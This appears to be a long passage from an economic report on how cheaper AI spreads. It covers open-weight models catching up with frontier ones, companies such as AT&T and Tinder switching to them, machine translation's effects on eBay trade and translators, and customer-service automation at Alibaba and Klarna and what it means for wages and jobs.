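At that point the leader spends 70 times as much as the follower, and its loss is 0.20 lower. After ten years it spends more than 300,000 times as much, but its loss is only 0.09 lower.

The timeline starts in 2017, when Gundlach and colleagues estimate that $1,000 was enough to train a leading model. For a follower with the training budget of GPT-2, a 2019 model that cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 to train, the gap would peak in the early or mid-2020s. But that date is sensitive to the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the gap would peak after about ten years. Market data give mixed support. By 2025, cheap models had closed much of the gap with the best models on one benchmark, but when Gundlach and colleagues compared models by size, the gap looked constant or growing.

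The model also assumes that the follower gets every improvement in methods as soon as the leader does. Changing that assumption in the same equations gives:

| When the follower gets better methods | Widest gap in loss | Gap after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.20, after 3.3 years | 0.09 |
| One year late | 0.28, after 2.5 years | 0.11 |
| Never | 0.55, after 5.8 years | 0.49 |

Delaying disclosure by a year makes little difference in the long run, but permanent secrecy would, because the follower could then rely only on cheaper hardware to catch up.

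Leading developers try to keep their methods secret. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on access to Anthropic's internal data that the company gave METR, an evaluation organisation. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. If METR is right, the leading developer's best tool for finding new methods may be a model that nobody else has.

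A follower may need less money, but more knowledge of methods, than the leader's budget suggests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. He adds that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 calculations, less than outsiders had usually guessed.

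So far followers have been getting that knowledge. *The Price of Progress* found that better methods cut the cost of running open models about threefold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. That range is probably too high as a general rate, since it seems to depend on a few early models that used an unusually large amount of computing for what they could do. Still, both estimates fit the one-year delay in the table much better than they fit permanent secrecy.

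A more basic problem with using loss to measure the leader's advantage is that loss describes a model after its first stage of training, on a large body of text. It leaves out *post-training*, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour, and in particular reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan makes this point about using loss to set limits on AI development, and oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives his figures. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149.

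Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their results hold for reinforcement learning, where models can learn things that aren't in human text. Two developers' models could reach the same loss and still differ greatly in what they can do. For now, the measured lag is better evidence than the equations because it includes the effects of post-training.

### What buyers do

Companies have begun to move work to open models, mostly to save money. *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on a Financial Times report, describes rising AI costs at the dating app Tinder. In January, Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI during 2026, but by July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year. Vinay Kuruvila, its chief technology officer, judged frontier models such as OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable capable enough for about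 90% of Tinder's tasks.

That means Tinder would have little reason to pay extra for most tasks once open models reach the frontier of autumn 2026, which could happen in 2027 if the lag stays at six to nine months. Tinder has started sending open models some of its users' requests, but the 90% figure doesn't mean they can already do that share of the work. The figure is also one executive's judgement, not a test result.

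AT&T, the American telecoms company, processes about 45 billion tokens a day. It runs around 40% of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year. It also trains open models further on its own data, after which they match or beat closed models on some tasks, according to 凤凰网. Software that sends each query to a cheaper model where possible has cut the cost of programming and some other tasks by up to 56%, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026). The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills* reports that AT&T plans to hold its employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI flat, so most of the growth should go to open models.

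The choice of model can decide whether a company that resells AI makes money. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* that model costs pushed the gross margin of Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, from about 50% to minus 50% by June. The margin turned positive again after Harvey built a model on Moonshot's open Kimi K3. Pilz and colleagues expected a slight lead to bring outsized rewards in fields such as law, but an open model was good enough for Harvey to build on.

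The broadest figures come from Vercel, which runs a gateway similar to OpenRouter's marketplace. Open models handled 7% of its tokens in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026, when they accounted for only 14% of spending. A token from an open model therefore cost about an eighth as much that August, on average, as one from a closed model. Most of the money still went to closed models, presumably for harder work.

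Gateway data can overstate or understate the share of open models. Like OpenRouter's figures, they leave out people and firms that deal directly with OpenAI or Anthropic, which probably inflates the share. Developers who use a gateway can also switch models more easily than most firms can. But the data also leave out open models that companies run on their own machines. Digital Realty, a data centre operator, has an internal chat system of this kind and keeps customer data away from outside frontier models. Token counts are also a poor measure of work done, because a model that reasons at length uses more tokens for the same answer.

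### What could stop the spread

Open-weight models exist because a few companies choose to give them away. Some do it to attract developers, others to sell chips or cloud services, and those motives can change. Alibaba, which has released many open models, offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a paid service. Meta gave away its Llama models but withheld the weights of Muse Spark when it launched in April 2026. By October it was doing both. It released a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which runs on two desktop computers (Patience, 2026, *Patience on AI*). Meta earns nothing directly from either, so it is hard to predict how long it will keep releasing weights.

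If every developer stopped releasing open weights tomorrow, the existing open models would still work, and they would still do cheaply the tasks they are already adequate for. People waiting for better open models would lose out, though they might still get similar improvements from closed developers, who sell smaller versions of their own models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, from March 2026, scored 148.7 on Epoch's index, almost as much as the full GPT-5 had seven months earlier. But the seller of a closed model can raise its price or withdraw it.

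Limits on distillation would slow followers but not stop them. A frontier developer can forbid rivals to train on its model's answers, block users who request suspiciously many answers, or hide the model's reasoning. It is unclear how much this would lengthen the lag, because the lag figures don't separate what followers learned by distillation from what they worked out themselves. The developer could still distill its own models, so closed models would keep getting cheaper while open ones fell further behind.

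Governments have more control over hosted models than over open ones. An order to one company can cut off all the users of a hosted model on the same day, whereas control over open models has to come before release. One approach is to regulate models by the amount of computing used to train them. Gundlach and colleagues note that American rules have focused on models above 10^26 calculations and European rules on those above 10^25. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model from April 2026, took 9.7 × 10^24, just under the European threshold. A rule that required approval for every release would cover such a model, but only in the country that made the rule. Since many of the strongest open models come from China, the Chinese government could probably do more than the American government to cut off the supply.

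The US government has more influence over chips, through its export controls, and a chip shortage could also slow the spread of capabilities unintentionally. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, but that their share could grow a lot within a few years. Firms that host open models would then have to bid against those developers for the same chips. Hosting firms compete on price and have thin margins, so they would soon pass any increase in hardware costs on to their customers. The increase would matter to a firm like AT&T, which processes billions of tokens a day, but hardly to someone who already runs an adequate model on a gaming card.

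## Has machine translation ended the advantage of knowing languages?

Google released Translate on the web in 2006 and as a phone app in 2010, so the effects of cheap AI have been visible for longer in translation than in most tasks. It is also easy to see who might lose out, because knowing languages used to bring several kinds of advantage.

A firm that could write to foreign customers in their own language could sell to people its rivals couldn't reach. Frey, an Oxford professor who studies AI and work, compares the cost of language barriers in trade to that of tariffs. English speakers had a further advantage because, according to the OECD, English is the most taught foreign language in most countries' schools. An American university or publisher could reach educated people abroad without translating anything. Translators earned a living from a skill that takes years to learn, and governments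 were often short of linguists. On 10 September 2001, the US National Security Agency intercepted two Arabic messages hinting that something would happen the next day, but didn't translate them until 12 September. The messages were probably too vague to have prevented the attacks.

### Selling on eBay with imperfect translation

The best evidence on trade comes from a 2014 change at eBay, which *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2018) treats as a natural experiment. Shoppers in Spanish-speaking Latin America use eBay's American site, which had relied on Microsoft's Bing Translator to serve them. eBay switched to its own system for translating their searches in May and item titles in July. Bing had translated the search *ropa femenina* as "clothes female", while the new system produced "women's clothing". Three linguists judged both systems on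 the 500 most common searches, and at least two accepted 84.4% of Bing's translations and 91.4% of eBay's. For item titles, the share rose from 82% to 90%, according to MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*.

The researchers compared American sellers' exports to these countries with their exports to countries that didn't get the new system. The two had moved in parallel during the year before. Sellers might have sent goods to Mexico that they would otherwise have sent to China, which would exaggerate the effect. So the researchers also compared the sellers' exports with all American exports to the same Latin American countries, since most of those exports had nothing to do with eBay. The result was similar.

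In their 2018 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the number of items exported rose by 17.5%. In the 2019 journal version, they put the rise in exports at 10.9%, which MIT News reports is equivalent to the extra trade from making the world 26% smaller. The gains were larger where shoppers depended more on the words. Antiques and clothes gained more than phones and books, which have standard product numbers, and items with long titles gained more than those with short ones. Inexperienced buyers also responded more than experienced ones. This pattern would be hard to explain if something other than translation had caused the rise.

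A system that still got one title in ten wrong was good enough because a shopper only has to find a coat and recognise it as a coat, and the photograph and price help. A bad title usually costs no more than a lost sale. But Bing's translations were usable too, and replacing them with moderately better ones still increased sales a lot. At 82%, Bing was well short of the performance ceiling for this task. The study can't show how much a further rise, from 90% to 98%, would add.

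Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that buyers gained more than sellers. The value of exports rose less than the quantity (13.1% against 17.5%) because prices fell slightly, possibly because exporters competed with each other. The sellers were American and reached Spanish speakers without learning Spanish. The study doesn't measure whether sellers in Spanish-speaking countries such as Peru found more American customers.

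### How good translation is now

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly test in which many systems translate the same texts. For a long time, a professional's translation served as the answer key. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined how expert judges rated those professional translations alongside the machines'. In 2022 and 2023, a human translation came first in five of the six language pairs it could check. In 2024, the best machine beat the human translation in all three. Depending on the language pair, the judges found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human-translated passages.

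In response, WMT's organisers made the test harder by choosing difficult texts and giving the systems whole documents to translate, as Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. On that test, large language models did better than Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex on every task, according to Dranch (2025), in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*. In 2026 human translators came first again. *In the Blind* (2026) recalculated the rankings from the human judges' scores and found that translations people had written from scratch beat every machine's. Machine translations that people had corrected came second or eighth, depending on how the scores were averaged. This analysis had human translations for only six of its sixteen language pairs, and newer models have since overtaken the machines it tested, which included GPT-5.5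 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Still, the apparent victory of 2024 seems to have depended partly on easy texts, as with the saturated benchmarks described earlier.

The cheap systems also differ more from each other on difficult texts. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) reports automatic scores from the AI company Cohere. On an older WMT test, DeepL scored 81.8, Google Translate 80.8 and Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, 79.2. On the 2026 texts, which were scored by a different method, DeepL got 81.4, Gemma 79.5 and Google Translate 68.2. Gemma is small enough to run on the kind of gaming card that Epoch AI considered, so someone with a good home computer can now run a model that translates hard texts better than Google Translate, the best-known free service.

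*Hy-MT3* (2026), which introduces three open translation models from the Chinese company Tencent, gives the most detailed recent figures for languages with less written text. Two AI judges scored each translation out of 100. The table shows the two largest groups of languages, both paired with English, and a group of five that Tencent paired with Mandarin: Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian in its traditional script, Kazakh in Arabic script, and Cantonese.

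| Model | 33 widely used languages | 64 languages with less text | 5 languages paired with Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (closed) | 95.2 | 93.8 | 92.1 |
| Hy-MT3, 30 billion parameters | 94.8 | 92.7 | 83.9 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 | 55.8 |
| Hy-MT3, 1.8 billion parameters | 88.2 | 77.4 | 71.7 |
| Gemma 4 E2B (small, general-purpose) | 84.9 | 59.1 | 26.8 |

Even the small Gemma model is only 10 points behind GPT-6.1 Sol on the widely used languages, but it is 35 points behind on the 64 others and 65 points behind on the last group. Specialised training can close much of this gap quickly, if a company wants to do it. Tencent's smallest model scores 77.4 on the 64 languages, while its previous version, also from 2026, scored 26.9. Tencent's work makes Chinese services easier to use for people who read only Uyghur, but it also makes it easier for the Chinese authorities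 to read Uyghur messages.

Hy-MT3 covers 102 of the roughly 7,000 languages people speak. The *Proceedings for the Ninth Workshop on Technologies for Machine Translation* (2026) reports that small models struggled to translate to and from Friulan, Sardinian and four other languages of Italy, and that further training didn't help.

### Scores that flatter cheap models

Tencent's figures probably make its models look closer to the frontier than human readers would judge them to be. *In the Blind* gives the clearest reason for doubt. It collected translations from frontier and open models, used automatic scores to help pick the best version of each document, and entered the result in WMT, where human judges marked it. On documents where the entry used a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini, it averaged 81.4 points, about level with the six strongest entrants. On documents where it used an open model's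 translation, it averaged 65.2, which was 14 to 17 points behind the same six. On recorded speech, the averages were 80.1 and 52.5.

One of those open models was HY-MT1.5, Tencent's model from two generations before Hy-MT3. One of the automatic scores rated it close behind GPT-5.5 and Gemini, and rated TranslateGemma, another open model, above both. The true gap may be smaller than 14 to 17 points, because choosing translations by a faulty score tends to favor those whose faults the score misses. Tencent's newer AI judges are also better than that score at predicting what people think. But AI judges make mistakes too. The one in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked translations that people had written from scratch 13.3 on average, while human judges ranked them first.

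Automatic scoring can miss serious translation errors. When EuroLLM, an open model, was asked to translate a film dialogue into Kazakh, it produced fluent Russian. This output scored highest of the available translations on three automatic metrics. A person who knew either language would have seen the problem at once.

Tencent also counted errors in 5,000 real requests. Its previous large model made at least one mistake of meaning in 56% of them, and left something out or added something in 21%. Hy-MT3 cut mistranslations by 43% and omissions or additions by 74%. If those reductions apply to the same categories, about a third of Hy-MT3's translations still contain a mistake of meaning, and about one in twenty omit or add something. Many of these mistakes will be small, but the people who most need a translation can't tell which.

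### How much accuracy different uses need

Someone who wants the gist of a foreign news story can tolerate odd sentences and a few wrong details. An intelligence agency can use translation of the same quality for *triage*, sorting a mass of material so that people examine only the part most likely to matter. If such software had been available in 2001, a linguist might have seen the two Arabic messages on the day they arrived.

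Machine translation can cause harm when somebody acts on the gist it provides. In 2017, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian builder's Arabic caption, "good morning", into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested him without having an Arabic-speaking officer read the post, and held him for several hours before they realised the mistake. The software was adequate for a curious friend, and would have been for the police if they had used it only to decide what an Arabic speaker should read.

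Translations used to sell goods usually don't need to be much more accurate than those in the eBay study, though some products leave less room for error. Computer games, for example, contain hidden tags that control how text appears on screen, and *Hy-MT3* warns that one broken tag can break the game. A seller can check for broken tags automatically, without knowing the language.

In 1980, the family of Willie Ramirez, an 18-year-old in Florida, told hospital staff that he was *intoxicado*, meaning that something he had eaten had made him ill. The doctors understood "intoxicated" and treated him for a drug overdose while he was bleeding in the brain. He became quadriplegic, and the settlement was worth about $71 million. People made that mistake without using any software. At night, the realistic alternative to a translation app may be a frightened relative or a nurse with some school Spanish,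 and an app that is worse than a professional interpreter may still be better than either. The WMT results on recorded speech suggest that the choice of app matters a lot here.

An asylum claim leaves more time for checking. Suppose a professional check costs $30 and catches a serious mistake in one document in 50. Catching each serious mistake then costs $1,500, so the checks are worth paying for if such a mistake does more damage than that. A wrongful deportation does the applicant far more harm, but the authority that saves the $30 doesn't bear it. In 2023 the news site Rest of World reported that an American court had turned down an Afghan woman's asylum claim because her written application didn't match her interviews. An automated translation had changed "I" to "we", so she seemed to have contradicted herself about whether she had been alone.

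In a treaty, other problems may matter more than accuracy. Italy and Ethiopia signed the Treaty of Wuchale in 1889. The Amharic text allowed Ethiopia to use Italy's help in dealing with other powers, while the Italian text required it to, which made Ethiopia an Italian protectorate. The disagreement led to a war, which Ethiopia won at Adwa in 1896. A modern model would probably catch the difference in seconds. But the negotiators would still need to know which ambiguities the other side wanted, and each side would want a translator that the other didn't control.

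### What happened to translators

Translators lost work long before machines could match them. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google released its Translate app, and found fewer translator jobs where more people used it. Frey estimates that by 2023 there were about 28,000 fewer of these jobs than there would otherwise have been. Places that use Google Translate heavily may differ from others in ways that also affect translators, so the study used an instrumental variable, a statistical method that tries to isolate differences in use unrelated to local demand for translators. The results held up, and a set of placebo tests supported them.

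For years machine translation slowed the growth in translators' jobs but eliminated few existing ones. American employment of language professionals had almost tripled over 20 years, according to the OECD. Machines could already translate well between the major languages, but as Michigan Public (2024) reported, the expected mass loss of translators' jobs still hadn't happened. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* finds that translators' pay began to decline relative to the average for all workers in about 2010, when growth in their numbers also nearly stopped. More recently the number of translators has fallen. The article argues that inferior tools first take new work away from specialists and lower what people think the work is worth. Customers who will accept a free rough translation stop paying for a good one, even if the expert is still much better.

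Frey reports that employers in areas that use machine translation heavily also post fewer job advertisements requiring Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese, though the decline was smaller in IT and engineering. Lower demand from employers doesn't show that fewer people are learning languages, since many learn one because of a marriage, a move abroad or a school requirement.

### Who can now reach whom

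Small exporters benefit most clearly, at least until their competitors use the same translation software. Frey hopes that firms in Nairobi or Dhaka will use it to bid for international work and sell services to richer countries. This is plausible and would be a larger change than American sellers finding more buyers on eBay, but it is a forecast. Translating an offer doesn't give a new firm a reputation or a way to get paid. eBay already had a marketplace and a payment system, and Brynjolfsson told MIT News that few other changes were needed for translation to be useful there.

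Machine translation gives migrants more control over their own affairs when cheap systems handle their language well. Someone who can read a tenancy agreement or a letter from a school on a phone depends less on a bilingual relative or a paid middleman. A Spanish speaker in Chicago benefits much more than a speaker of a language with almost no written text. But officials may also use the software as a reason not to hire an interpreter.

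Governments can now publish in other languages for foreign audiences at almost no cost. A small foreign ministry can put out statements in 50 languages, which only large broadcasters could do before. Larger states can do the same, and they usually start with more viewers. Journalists and other investigators can also read sources they would once have ignored.

English-speaking institutions have lost some of the advantage of working in the most widely learned language, since a Korean university can now use machine translation to publish its courses in English or Portuguese. But translation also brings American courses to people who never learned English. Which effect is larger probably depends on what people want to read once they can read work in any language, and the most famous universities and publishers have an advantage there that has little to do with language.

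Fluent speakers keep the work that requires noticing what a translation leaves out. They can hear that a witness is using a polite phrase for something violent, or that a business partner's "yes" means "I heard you". Leading models in 2025 had much more trouble with idioms and puns than with references to holidays or customs. Fluent people can also build trust over dinner, and they can be held responsible for what they say. Barbara Leon, a translator in Spain interviewed in 2023 for Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*, works on contracts, divorce agreements and immigration records. Courts and government offices accept some of these only with an expert human's signature. That work depends on a legal rule as well as on skill, so a better model won't take it over unless the courts change the rule.

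## Who gains when customer service and office work are automated?

A customer writes to a shop because a parcel hasn't arrived. Someone has to recognise the request, look up the order, apply the shop's rule on late deliveries, and either reply or hand the case to a person with more authority. Much other office work, such as expense claims and invoice queries, follows the same steps.

Recognising the request takes a reasonably good model, because customers write vaguely and sometimes ask for two things at once. Looking up the order takes hardly any intelligence but requires access to the shop's records. Applying the rule takes both intelligence and access, because the model has to identify the right rule and the shop has to let it issue the refund. Writing a reply is easy for current models. Handing over at the right time is harder, because the model has to detect that it can't handle the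 case.

Access to a company's systems can matter more than the quality of the model. Advisers at the cosmetics company L'Oréal used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to give a customer a discount code, and now they type a single prompt. Even a brilliant model couldn't issue the code without a connection to L'Oréal's systems. AI tools have cut the time advisers spend on a case by 64%, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026).

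Few firms seem to have made these connections. In a survey by Talkdesk, 98% of organisations used AI somewhere in their dealings with customers, but only 15% had linked AI agents across departments to resolve requests from start to finish. Talkdesk sells software for this purpose, so it stands to gain if the gap looks large (Agile Brand Guide, *Companies are deploying AI in customer experience faster than they can make it work*, 2026).

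### What an assistant did for support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of AI in this kind of work, covers 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses. An assistant built on an early GPT model read each chat and suggested replies, which the agents could ignore. Training places were scarce, so agents got the assistant at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The researchers compared how agents' work changed after they got the assistant with how it changed over the same period for agents who didn't yet have it.

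Agents resolved about two problems an hour before they had the assistant, and 15% more with it. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents who had the assistant from their first day did as well after two months as others did after more than six.

One would expect this pattern if the software supplied a fixed level of quality that was enough for most chats. It would raise novices towards that level, which experts had already reached. Its makers had trained it on past conversations and marked those by top performers, so it passed some of the top performers' methods on to other workers. An employer with such a tool has less reason to pay extra for experience.

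The lack of improvement among experts shows a limit of this assistant, but not necessarily of the job, and a 2026 model might help experts too. A limit in the job itself would produce a result that stays the same however good the advice is, and a trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba comes closer to showing that. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba gave an assistant to a random half of 5,940 fairly new agents in early 2024. Customers rated the agents with the assistant slightly higher, by 0.04 points out of 5, but were just as likely to come back within three days with the same problem. Alibaba's rules fixed what an agent could offer, so even a better model couldn't get a customer a refund that the policy forbids.

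Ni and colleagues also found that the agents with the lowest ratings gained 0.81 points and those with the highest lost 0.28. The direction fits the earlier study, but the size may be exaggerated. Agents picked because they had a bad month usually do better the next month anyway. The estimated gain for the bottom fifth makes no allowance for this rebound, since it is about as large as the whole rise in their ratings, from 2.18 to 2.98. The best agents seem to have lost points because they were distracted, as they spent more time in other chats and answered more slowly.

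### When the software works alone

An assistant still needs an agent. Alibaba later tested a system that talked to customers and carried out the work itself, with a person supervising. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, describe a randomised trial from August 2024 with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba considered only 5.8% of the chats standard enough for the system. Of the 11,069 that it took on, this is how they ended:

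| What happened | Share of chats | Change in rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35% | −0.86 |
| Alibaba's monitoring software found the problem too hard for the AI | 44% | no clear change |
| The monitoring software found the customer annoyed | 9% | −0.93 |
| The supervisor stepped in first | 12% | −0.52 |

The ratings are relative to similar chats that people handled from start to finish. If the AI completed 35% of eligible chats, it could handle only about 2% of all chats without a person. That figure is out of date because models have improved a lot since mid-2024, and no trial of similar quality shows the current share.

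Chats that the AI finished alone were 65% shorter, and customers were no more likely to return with the same problem, but they liked the service much less. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how the AI communicated, but some customers may instead have given up, in which case they wouldn't have returned either. Handing annoyed customers over to a person didn't help much. The workers sent fewer messages and made less effort in these chats, and customers were 6 percentage points more likely to return.

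Some customers benefited without interacting with the AI. Workers who supervised it had more attention left for their other chats, and customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher. Across all chats, the average time per chat fell by 3.2%, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contacts.

### Klarna's return to human agents

The most famous case of replacement is at Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments. In February 2024, Klarna (2024) announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's models had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That was two thirds of the company's customer service chats and the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said customers were as satisfied as with human agents, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and a case took under 2 minutes instead of 11. It expected $40 million in extra profit that year, or about $1.45 a conversation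 at the first month's volume.

These figures come from Klarna itself, which had an interest in impressing investors. Human agents probably handled the harder chats, which would make the assistant look faster than if both had handled the same cases. By December 2024 Klarna had stopped hiring. Fortune (2024) reported that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had promised the remaining staff part of the gains through faster pay rises.

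In mid-2025 Klarna began hiring human agents again. Siemiatkowski said they would provide a VIP service while AI answered the easy questions, which meant Klarna could offer human help to its better customers as an extra. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes a plan to recruit agents from among Klarna's customers, who could log in when demand rose. The AI assistant's workload kept growing, although many people took the hiring as an admission that replacing staff had failed. By early 2026 Klarna credited the assistant with the work of 800 agents, or more than 850, depending on the report.

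Klarna still plans to shrink. In February 2026 Siemiatkowski expected the staff to fall from 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% leave each year (Fortune, 2026). At that rate, Klarna would fall below 2,000 in two years if it replaced nobody, so the plan allows for a lot of hiring. A growing share of the staff will support customers.

Average pay at Klarna has risen 60% since 2022, according to *Sweden's Klarna surpasses $1 billion in fourth-quarter revenue as US growth speeds up* (Mukherjee, 2026). Some of that increase must come from real raises, but an average also rises when lower-paid people leave. Companies often hire outside contractors for support work, as the software firm in the assistant study did, and a client's payroll doesn't include the contractors' agents who lose work.

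### So-so automation

Automation can replace workers without producing much gain. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, distinguish two effects of automating a task. It reduces demand for the people who used to do the task, and it lowers costs, which leaves customers and firms with more to spend and so raises demand for workers elsewhere. *So-so* technologies are just good enough for firms to adopt but hardly better or cheaper than the workers they replace. They reduce demand for those workers while barely raising it elsewhere, so wages can fall with little gain for anyone to share.

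Acemoglu and Restrepo judge whether automation is "so-so" by comparing a system with the worker it replaces, not with a better system, so adequate AI isn't the same as so-so automation. An adequate support bot can be a great improvement on paying people, or hardly any improvement.

Suppose a firm pays an agent $5 to handle a support case. Software can handle it for 25 cents, including computing, connections to the firm's records and occasional corrections. If the agent's next job pays $4 for the same amount of time, the agent loses $1 and everyone else gains $4.75, for a net gain of $3.75. Now suppose mistakes and human takeovers raise the software's cost to $4.75. The firm still switches because it saves 25 cents, but the agent still loses $1, for a net loss of 75 cents. This can happen because the firm compares the software's cost with the agent's wage, not with what the agent could earn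 elsewhere.

So-so automation can persist in customer service, even though computing for a chat now costs very little, because a firm can shift costs onto its customers. If a customer values time at $15 an hour and spends an extra 20 minutes arguing with a bot, the lost time alone is worth $5, more than the firm's whole saving. A firm whose customers can't easily leave has little reason to prevent this loss.

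### Who keeps the savings

In the better version of the example, the saving is $4.75 per case. Who gets it depends on which party has no close rival. A model developer or software seller without one can charge nearly all of it, leaving the employer perhaps 50 cents as a reason to switch. If employers compete with each other, they pass that remainder on to customers.

| Who has no close rival | Model developer | Software seller | Employer | Customers |
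|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | $4.25 | 0 | 0 | $0.50 |
| Software seller | 0 | $4.25 | 0 | $0.50 |
| Employer | 0 | 0 | $4.75 | 0 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | $4.75 |

The agent loses the same $1 in every row. Workers get part of the savings only if they can bargain for it or if the employer wants to keep them on staff.

Model developers are in a weak position when the task is routine. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked sales on OpenRouter's marketplace and found that a frontier model's share of revenue halves within about twelve weeks of its launch period. Newer models from rivals take most of the lost share, and the price of a given level of quality falls by about 70% a year. Firms such as AT&T and Tinder add to this pressure by moving work to open models. Developers aren't getting poorer, because the market grew about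 twelvefold over a typical frontier model's first year, which roughly made up for the lost share. But they have to keep releasing better models, and they can't charge much for answering routine customer questions that last year's models could already handle. In translation, however, a frontier model's share didn't decline at all, perhaps because buyers saw no reason to change.

Software sellers can do better, because a firm that has connected a support system to its orders, payments and customer accounts won't want to repeat that work with another seller. In *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, Watkins (2026) describes the move from selling tokens to selling whole agents as an attempt to create this kind of dependence. Watkins advises firms to limit contracts for routine AI to 12 months and to insist on the right to take their prompts and workflows with them. Following this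 advice moves some of the money from the second row of the table to the third or fourth.

Whether employers or customers gain depends largely on the industry. Watkins expects routine call-centre automation to improve a firm's margins but not its position against competitors, who can buy the same automation. Where firms compete on price, those margins are unlikely to last. An online clothes shop will probably have to pass the savings on to customers through lower prices or quicker service, but a water company with no competitors can keep them unless a regulator intervenes.

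The support-agent study shows how workers might not earn more even as they become more productive. Managers at the firm estimated that bonuses for hitting targets, such as chats per hour, made up 20 to 40% of an agent's pay. The assistant would raise those bonuses until managers raised the targets. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on pay, so they couldn't tell whether agents earned more or the targets went up. They also ask whether firms should pay the top agents for the conversations that trained the assistant. Those agents gained little from it themselves, and they now work beside novices who can do more of what used to set them apart.

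### What has happened to jobs

Most firms have not made large cuts. In October, Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 heads of customer service and found that 20% had reduced the number of agents because of AI, while 55% had kept staffing stable and served more customers. Some firms have made large cuts. Customer Experience Dive reports that the software company Salesforce went from about 9,000 support staff to about 5,000. In February, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that had cut service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. In April, Gartner (2026) reported that 31% of service leaders had made AI-driven layoffs or planned them by early 2027, and that 63% were shrinking their teams gradually by not replacing people who left.

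Contact centres can shrink very quickly by not replacing agents who leave. According to estimates that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, 60% of agents leave every year. A firm that stopped hiring would have only 40% of its agents left after twelve months, without dismissing anyone. Layoff counts therefore miss much of what matters, which is whether firms still hire beginners.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, including customer service and software development, relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in those occupations held steady or grew. AI isn't the only possible cause, because technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and interest rates had risen.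 The researchers allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, but a firm that needs to save money for any reason may start by hiring fewer juniors.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark across eleven occupations, including customer support, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Using chatbots had no measurable effect on either, and the study could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. Users reported saving about 2.8% of their working hours, or roughly an hour a week. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) takes these results as a sign that firms have to reorganise work before they gain much from AI, which fits the L'Oréal case.

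Both studies can be right. The Danish one mostly describes people who already had jobs, and it averages over many kinds of work. It also stops in 2024, when workers were using chatbots as helpers. If a firm keeps its staff but hires fewer graduates, the pay and hours of its existing staff don't change. Using American data on résumés and job advertisements, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) found that firms that adopted generative AI came to employ fewer juniors than other firms did, mainly because they hired fewer, not because they dismissed more. Denmark's labour market also differs from that of the United States, and neither study covers the more independent agents of 2026.

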